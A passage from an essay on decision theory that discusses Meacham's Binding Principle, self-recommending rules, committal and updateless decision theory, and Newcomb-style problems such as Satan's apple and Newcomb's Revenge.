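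Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in two minutes. A piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth ½, the second ¼, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Her choice about one piece doesn't affect her choices about the rest. Whatever she does about the others, taking any one piece makes her slightly better off, because a single piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. So she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

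If Eve could bind herself at the start, she would commit to taking, say, the first ten pieces, worth 1 − 1/1,024 in total, and stay in Eden. No policy is best here, since eleven pieces would be better still, so an agent choosing a policy to install would have to settle for one that was good enough. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that Eve isn't irrational, and that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations. Meacham turns this into what he calls the Binding Principle: if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory.

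The principle has a direct bearing on self-endorsement, which Meacham, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, calls self-recommendation. A rule recommends itself, from the standpoint of some set of beliefs and values, if the behaviour of someone who follows the rule is among the behaviours that the rule ranks highest. Meacham leaves out three kinds of agent, because their wish to behave differently says nothing against the rule:

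- An agent who expects to forget something. If she knows that a coin landed heads but will have forgotten by the time she can bet on it, she would like to be someone who always bets on heads.
- An agent who expects her values to change. If she cares about happiness now but will later care only about money, she would like to be someone who goes on promoting happiness.
- An agent who expects to break the rule. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar would like to be someone who goes there and doesn't drink, but she stays at home because she expects to give in.

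Even without these cases, EDT fails the test with transparent boxes and CDT fails it with Satan's apple. But Meacham finds that both theories recommend themselves if we consider only agents who can bind themselves, because binding is then an available act and each theory recommends it. By the Binding Principle, neither theory's failure then counts against it.

This uses the argument from self-modification to defend CDT. An agent that can rewrite itself can bind itself, so its departure from CDT is an example of CDT working properly. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the same departure a defect.

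The Binding Principle doesn't excuse every loss, and it helps EDT more than CDT when we compare how rich their followers become. Meacham describes a case in which evidential agents do badly. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win its bet. An evidential agent bets on the Red Sox whatever it hears, because it would rather win $2 than $1 and rather lose $1 than $2. Over ten games it expects to lose $7, while a causal agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7. An evidential agent that could bind itself beforehand would also bet on the Yankees every time, so by the Binding Principle its losses don't count against EDT. But if Newcomb's predictor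 made her forecast before the agent was born, a causal agent stays poor even if it can bind itself, so the principle doesn't excuse its poverty.

Retro blackmail belongs with that last case. The causal agent has the chance to bind itself, declines, and loses $100 million. A defender of CDT can't attribute this loss to an inability to bind, so they have to argue that declining was right.

Meacham himself rejects the Binding Principle, because an agent that can bind itself has more acts to choose from and so faces a different problem. Telling Eve that she would have been all right if she could have bound herself only tells her how she would have done in another situation. He notes that omniscience would be useful too, but we don't excuse a rule's bad results just because an omniscient agent would have avoided them.

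Meacham accepts the weaker principle that a bad result isn't a fault in any particular rule if no rule could avoid it without the agent binding itself. This principle doesn't excuse the standard theories, because some rules do avoid these results without binding. His example is committal decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the strategy that is best by its initial beliefs and values, whether or not it bound itself to that strategy. The agent's actions can still depend on what it has learned. The theory is close to the updateless theory that Wei Dai proposed in the same year, and it raises the same question of which beliefs count as initial. The possible answers Meacham mentions are the agent's first beliefs, the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence at all, and the initial beliefs of an ideal agent in its situation.

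Committal decision theory has problems of its own. It implies that the alcoholic should go to the bar, because her best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to drink once she is there. Meacham concludes that a rule's failure to recommend itself counts against it but must be weighed with other considerations, and he allows that a standard theory might still be the most plausible overall. This claim is much weaker than line 1, but I find no comparable difficulty in it.

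Agents do not always want the power to bind themselves, either. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* adapts a problem by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. A transparent box is empty, and an opaque box holds $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The agent can take only the opaque box, take both, or let a coin decide. The predictor foresees which of these three options the agent will choose, but not how the coin will land. The agent then bets on whether the predictor's forecast was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

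| Plan | She forecast one box | She forecast both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

Suppose a causal agent must choose a whole plan at once. If it settles on the top row, it expects that the predictor forecast one box, and it would then prefer the $175 in the fourth row. Every other plan except the last undermines itself in a similar way, and the last is worth $75 on average. But an agent that makes the two choices separately can take one box, bet "right" and get $125. Schwarz concludes that the agent shouldn't bind itself here, even if it could. His result depends on a version of CDT in which the agent considers the choices it could stick with and picks the one that would be the best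 news for it. Neal examines Ahmed's original problem and concludes that the scenario is impossible.

Philosophers use the term "decision instability" for cases where a plan undermines itself as soon as the agent adopts it. An agent can have this problem without wanting to replace its decision theory, and vice versa.

### Whether stability is enough

A theory could endorse itself and still be absurd. Arbital's example is the rule "always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet". An agent following this rule would choose alphabetical decision theory over causal and logical decision theory, but it would switch if somebody offered it "aardvark decision theory". It is easy to find rules that are stable whatever the alternatives. An agent that always left its code alone would never replace itself, however badly it chose.

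Arbital accepts the point and compares decision theories to maps. Accurate maps of a city agree with each other because the city is consistent, but inaccurate maps can also agree. Similarly, a correct decision theory must endorse itself, but self-endorsement does little to show that a theory is correct. Arbital says the consistency of logical decision theory would be unimpressive if agents who followed it ended up poorer or had to believe falsehoods, and argues separately that they do neither.

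Nesov raised a related worry in a 2009 discussion, calling updateless theory "rather vacuous" because it achieves reflective consistency "pretty much by definition" and gives an agent little guidance on how to choose its strategy. If an agent judges everything by one fixed set of beliefs, its later selves have no other basis for disagreeing with its earlier ones. The tiling theorems also hold however bad those beliefs are.

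Another participant replied that Dai's version of the theory isn't empty, because it lets the agent find the right decision when it needs one, without fixing its strategy permanently from a privileged vantage point. Nesov answered that these separate decisions must then fit together, and each must allow for mistakes in the others. At that point it hardly matters that one agent makes them all, and the theory needs a general account of cooperation. Dai added that nobody knew how to assign a probability to an unproved mathematical statement, let alone measure the correlation between two agents that aren't nearly identical.

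The charge that updateless theory is empty is therefore too strong, since the theory gives advice that CDT and EDT reject, such as paying the mugger after heads. But the charge contains some truth, because the theory's consistency is almost automatic. Whether its advice is good depends on the agent's starting beliefs and on what the agent thinks its choices control.

If consistency isn't enough, the argument has to rely more on results, which depend on which problems an agent meets. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box if she has worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, but people who would take only one in the original get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000.

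If both predictors are right 99% of the time, the averages are as follows:

| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Would take one box in the original | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Would take both in the original | $11,000 | $991,000 |

An agent equally likely to face Newcomb's problem or the Revenge does slightly better if it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An updateless agent would consider this when choosing its policy, so it wouldn't necessarily take one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by requiring that payoffs depend only on behaviour in the problem at hand. Arbital's broader description of a fair problem seems to include the Revenge, since it allows payoffs to depend on how an agent would behave in any situation.

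A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people judge each other's trustworthiness all the time, but vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz doubted that everyday life contains so many Newcomb problems, because real people also care about each other, their integrity and their reputations. The reader is probably right that being trustworthy is rewarded more often than being exploitative, but that is a fact about our world, not about rationality.

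*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) tries to rank theories by the expected utility of following them. It shows that CDT does better than EDT, and that a third theory, PDT, does best of all, provided that agents have correct models of their situation and that the theory they follow affects their utility only through the act it leads to. The smoking lesion meets the second condition, but problems seem to violate it when the agent's theory also shapes a forecast that affects the payoff. So the ranking doesn't settle the cases in which agents want to rewrite themselves.

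Good results and reflective consistency can also conflict. In Dai's tournament, a causal AI gets 6 where a timeless one would get 5. Dai asked which would be better if you had to choose between being reflectively consistent and winning. Anyone who values reflective consistency mainly as a sign of good results should choose winning.

### An instability in taking one box

Pruss argues that principles favouring one box are also unstable. Suppose the predictor is very accurate but fallible, and you know that you are firmly committed to taking one box. You can then be confident that she foresaw this and that there is money in both boxes, so you should obviously take both. If she is right 99% of the time, taking both has an expected value of $991,000, and taking one has an expected value of $990,000. You may predict that you won't take both, but Pruss sees nothing odd in that, because people often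 foresee that they will fail to do the rational thing. Someone firmly committed to taking both boxes can be confident that the opaque box is empty, but taking both is still the best she can do, so her commitment is stable.

*Two-boxing is irrational* reaches the opposite conclusion about her. It separates the time before an agent forms a view of what he will do from the time after, and argues that a committed two-boxer can't justify his choice. He can say that he will get more than nothing, or that whatever he gets will be more than he would have got by taking one box, but the paper holds that neither reason is enough. It claims that no other justification is available and concludes that his choice isn't rational. Causal decision theorists give the second reason for two-boxing, so they will reject the claim that it isn't enough.

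Pruss's argument works well against EDT, because an evidential agent that is already certain of its own character takes both boxes, as the tickle defence predicts. The argument is less effective against logical decision theorists. It relies on the premise that anyone who knows what is in the boxes should take both, which they deny when the boxes are transparent. Pruss acknowledges that some people disagree with him about that case.

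They can also question how firm the commitment is. If an agent would take the extra $1,000 once it noticed its commitment to leave the money, a good predictor would have foreseen that, and the opaque box would probably be empty.
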